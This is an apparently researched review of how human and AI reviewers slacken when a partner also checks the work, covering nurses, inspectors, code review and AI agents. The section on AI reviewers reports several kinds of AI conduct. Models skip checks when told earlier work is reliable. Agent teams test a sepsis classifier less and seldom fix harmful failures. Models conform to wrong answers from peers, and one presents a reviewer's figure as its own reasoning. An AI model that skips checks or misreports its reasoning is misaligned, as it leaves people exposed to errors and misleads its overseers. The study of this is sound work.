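(chance of a defect) × (chance the partner misses it) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss) > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of items have a defect and a proper check catches 80% of defects. A reviewer loses 100 points for each defect that gets through and 1 point for the effort of each check. For a reviewer working alone, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 points on average, which is more than the 1 point it takes. After a partner who catches 80% of defects, the same check saves only 0.32 points, so a self-interested reviewer stops checking.

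| The reviewer's situation | Value of a check that costs 1 |
|---|---|
| Works alone | 1.6 |
| Partner catches 37.5% of defects | 1.0 |
| Partner catches 80% | 0.32 |
| Partner catches 80%, but 10% of items have a defect | 1.6 |
| Partner catches 80%, but the reviewer answers for every defect personally missed | 1.6 |

In the last row, the partner's catch no longer protects the reviewer, so the partner drops out of the calculation.

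Stopping is sometimes the right choice. If a defect costs the organisation only 100 in total, the second check costs 1 and saves 0.32, so the organisation should not want it either. The reviewer's and the organisation's interests conflict when the reviewer bears only part of the loss. If a defect costs the organisation 1,000 and the reviewer 100, the second check saves the organisation 3.2 but is worth only 0.32 to the reviewer.

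Matters get worse if both reviewers reason this way and neither knows whether the other has checked a given item. In one stable outcome, one reviewer does all the checking. If they behave alike, the only stable outcome is that each checks 47% of items at random, because the expected benefit of a check then equals the effort it takes. Each catches 37.5% of the defects, and 39% get past both of them, whereas a single reviewer would have let through 20%.

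Reviewers rarely stop checking altogether, and two who have become somewhat less careful can still catch more defects than one careful reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, independently, together they miss 4%. If each misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is still less than half of the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. The pair does no better than that reviewer only when each misses about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20.

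That margin is smaller when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5 and each reviewer misses 20% of errors, 12% get past both. If each misses 31%, about 20% get past both, so the pair does no better than one reviewer who misses 20%.

This loss of effort is called social loafing. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. In 1993, the psychologists Karau and Williams gave an explanation that resembles the formula. They proposed that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to help produce a result they value. When a partner already catches nearly everything, a reviewer's effort can add little.

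### What a reviewer approves without looking

How much harm an inattentive reviewer does depends on which verdict is easiest to give. In the earlier example, a software team merges a change only if both reviewers approve it, and each reviewer independently approves 85% of sound changes and 10% of bad ones. Suppose the second reviewer stops reading half of the changes.

| Second reviewer | Sound changes merged | Bad changes merged |
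|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 72% | 1% |
| Approves the unread half | 79% | 5.5% |
| Refuses the unread half | 36% | 0.5% |

Approving by default leaves half of the changes with only one review. Refusing by default keeps bad changes out but also blocks most of the good ones. People notice default refusals quickly because authors complain, but approving by default can last for years because nobody complains about a quick approval.

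The middle row matches the results for two careful reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A second reviewer who copies the first verdict half of the time would produce the same results and have the same individual approval rate as a careful one. Counts of verdicts therefore can't distinguish copying from honest agreement over hard cases, so the experiments also record what people looked at and for how long.

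Whether a cursory review counts as an approval or a refusal by default can also depend on the task. A radiologist who barely searches a mammogram leaves it unmarked. If recalling the woman requires two flags, the unmarked mammogram counts as a refusal, and the programme misses cancers. If sending her home requires two clearances, it counts as an approval.

### Two people watching one machine

The first of the Berlin experiments, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), used a simulated chemical plant. The 36 participants, nearly all students, ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic, changed the coolant in two tanks and monitored an automated system that diagnosed reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings and compare them with it. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and the diagnosis was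 approved by default.

Half of the participants worked alone. The others were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint result would count. The system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much participants checked it, not whether they caught errors.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
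| Person with a partner | 85 |
| Pair, counting a check by either | 125 |

Two people working independently, each checking as much as a solo participant, would have covered about 137 diagnoses between them. The pairs achieved roughly half of that expected gain. Their lead over solo participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude from this that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. With so few participants, though, the result is also compatible with a useful gain.

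Over the 48 minutes, people working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, and people with a partner checked slightly less, so the gap between them widened. In an earlier experiment with 46 people, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) also found that people checked less with a partner, but their solo participants checked so much that pairs could do little better.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures for people to catch and tested a possible remedy. In two experiments, people again monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. People who had a partner and expected only the pair's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person.

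A 25% loss doesn't by itself explain why the experiments found no advantage for pairs. If people working alone catch 80% of failures, partners who catch 25% fewer catch 60% each, and together they should catch 84% if their errors are independent. Under the same assumption, the pair's advantage disappears only if solo workers catch at least 89%. So either the solo participants were very good, or partners tended to skip the same checks, or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments couldn't detect.

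The remaining participants also had a partner but expected to hear afterwards how they had done individually. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did show an advantage. This fits the formula, because someone who will be judged on their own misses gains nothing from a partner's catches. The result is also encouraging for anyone designing a two-approval rule, because the feedback came only after the work, so expecting it was enough to keep people monitoring well.

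### One inspector after another

Most double checks are sequential, with the second person checking an item after the first has finished with it. Cymek and Manzey studied this in 2022, again using a simulated chemical plant and giving participants two other tasks to do at the same time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results.

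In the blinded experiment, the second inspector didn't see the first one's verdicts, and neither inspector checked less than people working alone. In the open experiment, the second inspector saw scripted verdicts from a partner who almost never erred. These second inspectors checked much less and missed more of the defects that their partner had overlooked. First inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their work, kept up their effort.

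So knowing that they had a partner was not enough to make inspectors loaf here, although it had been in 2018. One difference is that the blinded inspectors had no evidence that their partner was any good. Under the formula, a reviewer's check is worth more when the partner's quality is unknown than when the reviewer has watched the partner work almost perfectly for half an hour. In both 2022 experiments, the pair still found more defects than one person did.

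The second inspectors in the open experiment also didn't put the effort they saved into the task they alone were responsible for. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that they were busy and moved their attention to where it would do more good.

Other studies support the idea that people respond to how good their partner appears. In an experiment that Conte and Jacobs published in 1997, which Cymek also describes, people checked a document that somebody else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

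Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found no loafing among people searching ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and pores. First inspectors who expected a colleague to repeat the work tried as hard as people working alone. Second inspectors didn't slacken either when told that their predecessor was highly experienced. But that predecessor had found only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors could see that some had been missed, which apparently influenced them more than what they had been told.

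### Following a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, the Berlin group replaced the first inspector with a machine (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened one patch at a time. This let the researchers record how much of each board participants uncovered and how long they took.

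Half of the students worked alone. The other half double-checked boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first. They had watched it move over a tray of boards, could hear it working behind a partition, and saw its red marks around defects. The researchers had actually scripted the marks, which were correct for the first 240 boards but left out five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

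Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The difference is less certain than it looks, because the published p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and took similar amounts of time, about 19 seconds per board at first and 11 by the end. They also reported trying about equally hard. The researchers suggest that the students kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed, which they call "looking but not seeing". They compare this with a study in which airline pilots looked at a display but did not notice that the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

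That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The mouse data show which patches a person uncovered, but not what the person took in. The statistical comparisons of time and area also left out the last 80 boards, which were the only ones with defects for the robot's partners to find.

The team still did much better than either member alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people working alone found about 80%. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and a student together missed fewer than two defects. They would have missed just under one if the students had searched as well as they did alone. Double-checking removed two-thirds of the robot's misses, though a factory that compared only the 3.3 with the 4.2 might conclude that it was a mistake.

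### Loafing or automation bias

The study was designed to test for social loafing, but unlike the solo group, people who followed the robot both had a partner and could see its verdicts. Automation bias could therefore produce the same result. A student might search an unmarked board thoroughly, notice a faint line and decide it can't be a scratch because the robot would have marked it.

Such a decision may even be reasonable, because by the last block the robot had marked all 72 defects so far, so an unmarked line was probably harmless. A student who demanded clearer evidence before adding a mark would have raised their threshold for marking without searching any less.

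Another possible cause is that unmarked defects were rare, since rare targets are easier to miss, with or without a partner. Students working alone came across 24 defects in every block of 80 boards, while the robot's partners had no unmarked defects to find in the first 240 boards.

*Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment in which people had no partner's verdict to copy, so only loafing could have reduced their output. They worked alone, with another person or with a robot, filling gift bags with cotton balls. They filled as many bags in each case, though those paired with the robot tended to report trying less. Filling bags is very different from searching for scratches, so this is only a hint that the robot's marks, rather than its presence, caused the misses in the circuit-board study.

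Bertović also tested an automated aid for finding and measuring flaws. Participants accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct results. Telling them that the aid was highly reliable didn't change how they saw its performance. Loafing alone wouldn't explain the rejections, since accepting everything would have been easiest.

In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to describe people mindlessly following a machine because they are reluctant to think its advice through. The term is useful when people both defer to the machine and make less effort, but it makes it harder to separate the two, and they need different remedies. Hiding the machine's marks until the person has recorded a verdict prevents copying, but someone who trusts the machine could still search carelessly. Scoring people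 on their own misses should counter loafing, but may do little for someone who searched carefully and believed the machine.

An experiment could separate the two by telling one group that a robot had already inspected the boards, but not showing them its marks. If that group also missed more defects than people working alone, automation bias could not be the reason.

### The same search with a human partner

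Cymek's 2024 experiments came close to that design, but with human partners. Participants looked for the letter E among Fs in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. An E appeared in 10% of the images, and a coloured frame warned people who took too long. Participants had no other tasks.

In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, inspectors knew that a partner would search the same images, but they never saw each other's marks. Neither the first nor the second inspectors showed any sign of loafing. First inspectors found 4.5 of the nine targets in each block, second inspectors found 4.1, and people working alone found 3.6. These differences could easily be due to chance. Pairs found 6.4 targets, or 71%. Two independent searchers with the inspectors' individual rates would find about 73%, so partners missed the same targets only slightly more often than expected by chance.

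In the open experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made. The marks were all correct in the first three blocks. The fourth block contained nine targets but had no marks.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Share of image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
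| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors. They were not significantly quicker than solo participants, however, so the difference does not show loafing, which means doing less than one would alone. Much of the gap arose because first inspectors took longer than solo participants (p = 0.07), perhaps because they knew that somebody would see their marks.

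The clearest change was that second inspectors made far fewer false alarms than anyone else. In the last block, they still found about as many targets as people working alone. They may have adopted a stricter threshold for adding a mark because their partner seemed never to miss anything. The fall in false alarms is not evidence that they searched less.

Whether people loaf knowingly affects how it can be stopped. Second inspectors agreed somewhat less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 versus 6.1 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.051). Cymek takes this as a sign that people adjust their effort deliberately, as the formula assumes. This evidence is weak, and in the robot study, people who found fewer defects reported trying just as hard as the others.

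These experiments had about 20 people per group, enough to detect large effects but not modest ones. The pairs were also partly artificial, because the computers weren't connected and Cymek combined people's results afterwards. In the open experiment, the second member of each pair therefore never saw the first member's real marks.

The main difference from the earlier experiments is workload. People withheld the most effort in the chemical plant, where every check took time from something else. In the formula, other duties make each check a greater burden, so a busy reviewer should stop sooner than one with nothing else to do. Cymek suggests the same explanation but notes that the tasks also differed in other ways and that nobody has yet tested the same task with and without the extra work.

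McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier research in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. They found nine studies outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of these studies. This doesn't always hold, since pairs in Cymek's later experiments found well over 50% more targets than people working alone.

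### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, in work where errors can harm patients and interruptions are constant. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which researchers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses of medicine to some 1,500 patients in an Australian children's hospital. The hospital's policy required two nurses to check most medicines independently, without telling each other the drug or dose beforehand.

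Of the 3,563 doses that needed such a check, 36 (1%) got one. For another 93%, two nurses took part, but one told the other something that could influence the check, such as the drug's name. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

The double checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. The observers counted as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a full double check, so the study can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

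The study also can't show why the checks achieved so little. A nurse who hears "five milligrams" and then reads the label may look less carefully, which would be loafing, or may look carefully but see what the colleague has led them to expect. The second problem resembles the one in open reading of mammograms. With only 36 independent checks, the observers couldn't tell whether independence would have helped.

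Double checks seemed more useful when nurses chose to make them. For medicines that didn't require a second nurse, they asked for one about a quarter of the time, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. One possible explanation is that nurses asked for help when they thought a mistake was likely, which is when a second check helps most according to the formula. But nurses who asked were also less likely to be doing another task at the same time, so the check itself may explain only part of the difference.

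The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that nurses can document a double check without having done it independently or attentively. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid dose, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which fewer than half of them did.

### When nurses really check independently

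Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) tested the independent checks that the wards had lacked. In their randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors. The nurses worked in pairs, and each pair used single checks for some of the work and independent double checks for some.

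| | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors independently, together they would catch 89%. The real pairs achieved about half of that improvement over a single nurse. Experienced nurses working in pairs came close to the 86% expected if they checked independently. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs than alone, and their apparent decline could be due to chance.

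The researchers looked for loafing by comparing each nurse's work when checking alone with the same nurse's work as the first of two checkers. Nurses with less experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone. Differences in skill can't explain this, because each nurse was compared with themselves. This is some of the best evidence that professionals, not only students in a laboratory, take less care when somebody else will check after them.

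It also differs from the Berlin results. There, first inspectors kept up their effort, and the risk came from second inspectors who could see a partner's good work. An inexperienced nurse checking first may assume that a more senior colleague will catch anything they miss. That trust seems to have been misplaced. A 26% difference means that these nurses caught roughly 58% of errors as first checkers. The pairs caught 67%, so the second nurse found only about a fifth of what the first had missed. Some of those errors were probably hard for anyone to see, like the false face matches that an algorithm passes on to a person.

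Westbrook's article makes the case against double checks sound stronger than the trial does. It reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. This figure must refer to each nurse individually, because pairs caught more errors than nurses checking alone. Loafing reduced the benefit of adding a second nurse but did not eliminate it overall.

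An earlier randomised simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that pairs of nurses who double-checked caught more errors than nurses who used single checks, although many errors still got through. In some cases the second nurse made matters worse by reassuring a colleague who had rightly been worried, or by hurrying them.

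Loafing by the first checker also makes a double check look more effective than it is. Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) argues that a "good catch" by the second person may be an error that the first would not have made alone. A hospital that counts only good catches credits the second nurse even for these. To measure what the second nurse adds, the hospital has to compare the errors that reach patients with and without the double check.

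Westbrook cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. Westbrook estimates that each second check takes six to nine minutes of a nurse's time, so the change frees many hours for other care. But the error count came from staff reports, so it may have missed mistakes that only a second nurse would have noticed.

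## AI reviewers, and people who approve work alongside them

Nurses and students took less care when they could rely on a partner. An AI reviewer could do the same only if it has some information about its partner and some control over how much it checks.

The mammography and face-matching systems in the earlier sections have neither. They are fixed classifiers whose thresholds only people can change, and a mammogram contains no information about whether a radiologist will also read it.

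Large language models that review code and documents, by contrast, read instructions that may describe the author or the next reviewer, and they often choose how many files to open. People can also lower the models' effort setting. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) compared effort settings for Claude 5.5 models that reviewed plausible but wrong code changes. At the high setting, the Opus model typically wrote 1,710 more tokens (word fragments) per change and used its tools two more times than at the low setting. Some low-effort reviews involved almost no checking. Choosing the low setting because a person will review the code anyway is a form of loafing in which the team, rather than the AI, decides to reduce the AI's effort.

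### An AI that expects a good draft

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured how much an AI checks when it believes earlier work is reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly accounts. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and a server counted the lookups, so the measure of effort didn't depend on the AI's own report.

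Under the instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a wrong figure that reached the client counted as 10 lost hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and none in 29 of 40 reviews. It missed nine of the 12 wrong figures in the 40 drafts, and they remained in the finished briefs.

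Reduced checking explains all of these misses. The server's log shows that whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the figure. The cause was often unclear in the studies of radiologists and students, who might have searched less or might have seen a fault and dismissed it.

The reviewer rarely made a partial check. In a separate test where the stated error rates were true, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked everything in about half of them, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. A partial check would have been useful, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

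The reviewer's choice was sensible given its instructions. If only 3% of drafts had been wrong, leaving one unchecked would have lost 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes needed for a full check. The problem was the false figure, and a warning didn't fix it. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews and then checked nothing. In another test, the instructions left out the drafter's record, and the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. Leaving out the record may work better than warning about it, though Lijo tested only one model on one kind of task.

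The experiment doesn't show what an AI does when it knows that a person will check afterwards, but the formula for a reviewer's effort in the previous section gives a prediction. If the person will catch 80% of the remaining errors, the AI's own check saves only a fifth as much, and the break-even error rate rises from 4.5% to 22.5%. An AI that did the same arithmetic would stop checking drafts with a 10% error rate, which Lijo's reviewer always checked in full. Adding a sentence about the later human check to Lijo's instructions would test this.

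### AIs that share a task with other AIs

The closest experiments pair AIs with other AIs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team in which one agent managed eight AI programmers. Each had to build a classifier that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No classifier could meet both the safety target and the cost target, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

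With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' classifiers caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two less capable models. The teams tested the assembled classifier less often than the single agent did, and they were less likely to try to fix a harmful failure when they found one.

Having the agents review each other's code didn't reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give all the agents a written safety specification. Similarly, people in Cymek's experiments kept up their monitoring when they expected feedback on their own performance.

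However, each agent in the team had a separate part to build, so an agent that kept to its part was also following instructions. The results don't show that an AI checks its assigned item less carefully because someone else will check it too.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested the incentive more directly, using a game in which an AI could either collect a small reward or pay for a check that would uncover a hidden danger to its partner. Checking always helped the pair as a whole, but the AI's share of the benefit varied. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the cost and always checked when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where checking left it worse off, even though it had worked out the payoffs correctly.

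Models differ in whether they act on a private incentive to skip a check, and the same model can behave differently in another setup. When Fable 5 played with another AI instead of a scripted partner, it checked in 56% of cases when the check was free and 6% when it had a modest cost.

An AI can also do the work and still go along with its partner. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that other AIs supported a wrong answer. When there were two of these AI auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show the effect. They call the effect "cognitive loafing", but some of it was conformity. In one condition, the models' reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but their final answers were right only 23% of the time.

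The order of approvals matters because an AI that reviews second may see the person's opinion first. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), language models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. In financial audits, according to *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), an AI that defers to a reviewer's unsupported opinion no longer provides an independent check, and it usually presents the revised figure as its own reasoning without citing the reviewer. Hiding the person's verdict from the AI would prevent this deference, just as blinding does for a second radiologist.

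### Recruiters with better and worse advice

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications with AI recommendations. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI put in less time and effort, followed its recommendations more readily and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, whereas in Dratsch's experiment the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong advice.

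A better AI justifies less checking, but this needn't lead to worse decisions. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate spends less time on a better AI's work and lets through the same share of errors, as long as checking is still worth the effort. A reviewer who overestimates the AI saves time but lets more errors through. The recruiters may have overestimated the better AI, which would explain their results. Another possible explanation is that they had little to lose from a wrong assessment.

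A later experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants has the same ambiguity. The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. As Lijo reports, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 31 minutes, and those who also received an overview of how to write prompts were right 60.0% of the time and took 26 minutes. Both GPT-4 groups were faster and less accurate, as over-trusting reviewers would be, but the experiment didn't vary the AI's quality or the stakes. In both experiments, one person made the decision with advice, so neither tested a two-approval rule.

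In a survey of software workers for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% similarly said they pay less attention once an AI agent has performed reliably several times. But less effort doesn't always mean worse work. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 66.6% of reviewers who used language models for the machine-learning conference ICML reported less effort, and 76.2% reported better reviews. Both figures are the reviewers' own impressions.

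### Code review after an AI joins

Records from software companies show what people did, but AI usually changes the amount of code and how it is reviewed at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged changes per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

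| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The totals suggest that reviewers did not slacken, even though the share of changes that drew comments fell. Reviewers commented on 21% of changes, but there were 3.1 times as many changes, so the number of commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times what it was before, or 1.1 times per reviewer. He and colleagues likewise found that the typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept up the detailed reviews they had time for and approved most of the extra changes without comment. They could have done the same if no AI had reviewed the code.

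The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the same number of commented reviews covered a smaller share of the code. By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human review, so on those changes the AI had replaced the human reviewer instead of adding a second approval.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But this share doesn't measure how many bugs both reviewers missed, because somebody has to notice a bug before reversing the change that caused it, and developers often fix bugs without reversing anything.

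*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers of open-source projects who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each.

More comments would be evidence against reviewers slackening if people wrote them, but the published description doesn't make clear whether the total includes Copilot's comments. If it does, it could hide a fall in human comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that automated comments inflate apparent review effort unless researchers separate them from human ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, bots wrote about half of all comments, and the researchers left those comments out.

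Xu and colleagues also found that pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly. A faster merge could mean that Copilot caught problems early or that the maintainer looked less closely. Maintainers chose whether to use Copilot, and those who expected a rush of work may have been most eager to adopt it.

Adopting the AI reviewer changed how much code people and automated accounts submitted. Pull requests from people rose in the first month after adoption, then fell below the level in projects without Copilot, while those from automated accounts kept increasing. Even comparing the months before and after therefore mixes the effect of adding a second reviewer with the effect of having different work to review.

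A fall in human comments can also have a harmless cause, since a careful person has no reason to point out a bug the AI has already reported. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human comments covered a wider range, including questions about how the code works.

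*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found fewer human comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects as signs of automation increased, but projects that accept a lot of AI-written code may differ in other ways. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Who submitted the code may therefore matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

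*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an experiment at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-written corrections increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%. Engineers felt responsible for checking the corrections too, and the increase disappeared when the software hid them from reviewers by default. But the corrections were extra code to read, not a second opinion on the original code. As with radiologists who had more AI marks to inspect, the extra time doesn't show that anyone checked the rest more carefully.

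### When the queue gets longer

A reviewer with too much work may check less even without trusting the AI any more than before. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with the mathematics of queues. Their model treats the reviewers as one team that handles tasks arriving at random. The average wait before a review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

where ρ is the share of the team's time that the work takes up, and c is the standard deviation of the task times divided by their average. The first factor rises steeply as the team approaches full capacity. It is 1 when the team is busy half of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

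Suppose a review takes ten minutes on average and c is 1. If three changes arrive per hour, the team is busy half the time and a change waits ten minutes. If 5.4 arrive per hour, the team is busy 90% of the time and a change waits an hour and a half. If the team then spends one more minute on each review, the wait rises to 13 minutes in the first case and 18 hours in the second.

Careful review therefore causes much more delay when the queue is long, because each extra minute holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the best response is to check only the riskier AI outputs and to spend less time even on those. The reviewers in their model cut back because of the delay, not because they expect a partner to catch the errors. That would be consistent with the silent approvals that He and colleagues observed, though nobody has fitted the model to that company's data.

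The response has a limit, because the same team must spend time repairing missed errors. These errors also make task times less predictable, which lengthens the queue further. AI help can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing the output and repairing the errors reviewers miss take less human time than doing the work by hand.

Bartolucci and Vivo model an AI that produces the work. An AI reviewer could shorten the queue by catching errors before a person sees them, or lengthen it by adding comments to read and attracting more submissions. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Those who used AI for review, or saw more of its comments, reported no less difficulty with the volume of reviews. This doesn't show that AI failed to help,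 because people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to use it.

Reviewers may also stop checking abruptly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a small difference in the ability to spot AI errors can determine whether a worker verifies the AI's work or accepts it unchecked. Either choice can be rational, depending on the effort it requires of that worker. A manager who expects checking to decline gradually could miss the change.

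### How to measure slackening in code review

None of these software studies isolates slackening. An experiment could do so by giving reviewers the same number and mix of changes, some with planted bugs, and randomly assigning them to one of three conditions:

- **No AI.** The reviewer works alone.
- **Hidden AI review.** The reviewer knows that an AI has approved the change, but can't see its comments before recording a verdict.
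- **Visible AI review.** The reviewer sees the comments from the start.

If reviewers in the hidden condition open fewer files, run fewer tests and find fewer bugs than those working alone, they are making less effort, since they can't see any comments to copy. If they search just as thoroughly but object less often, the AI's approval has changed their threshold for objecting. The difference between the hidden and visible conditions shows whether the comments help or mislead reviewers. Giving half of the reviewers in each condition twice as many changes to review would measure the effect of workload separately.

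The planted bugs should be ones that the AI missed, since its objection would block the others. These bugs may be harder for people to catch than a random set, like the false matches that get past a face-recognition algorithm.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 60% of these bugs when working alone, but become less careful alongside an AI and catch only 50%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 400 bugs per condition, and more if each reviewer handles many of them. The experiment would also have to run long enough for reviewers to learn how good the AI is, and the planted bugs would have to be rare enough that reviewers don't come to expect one in every change.
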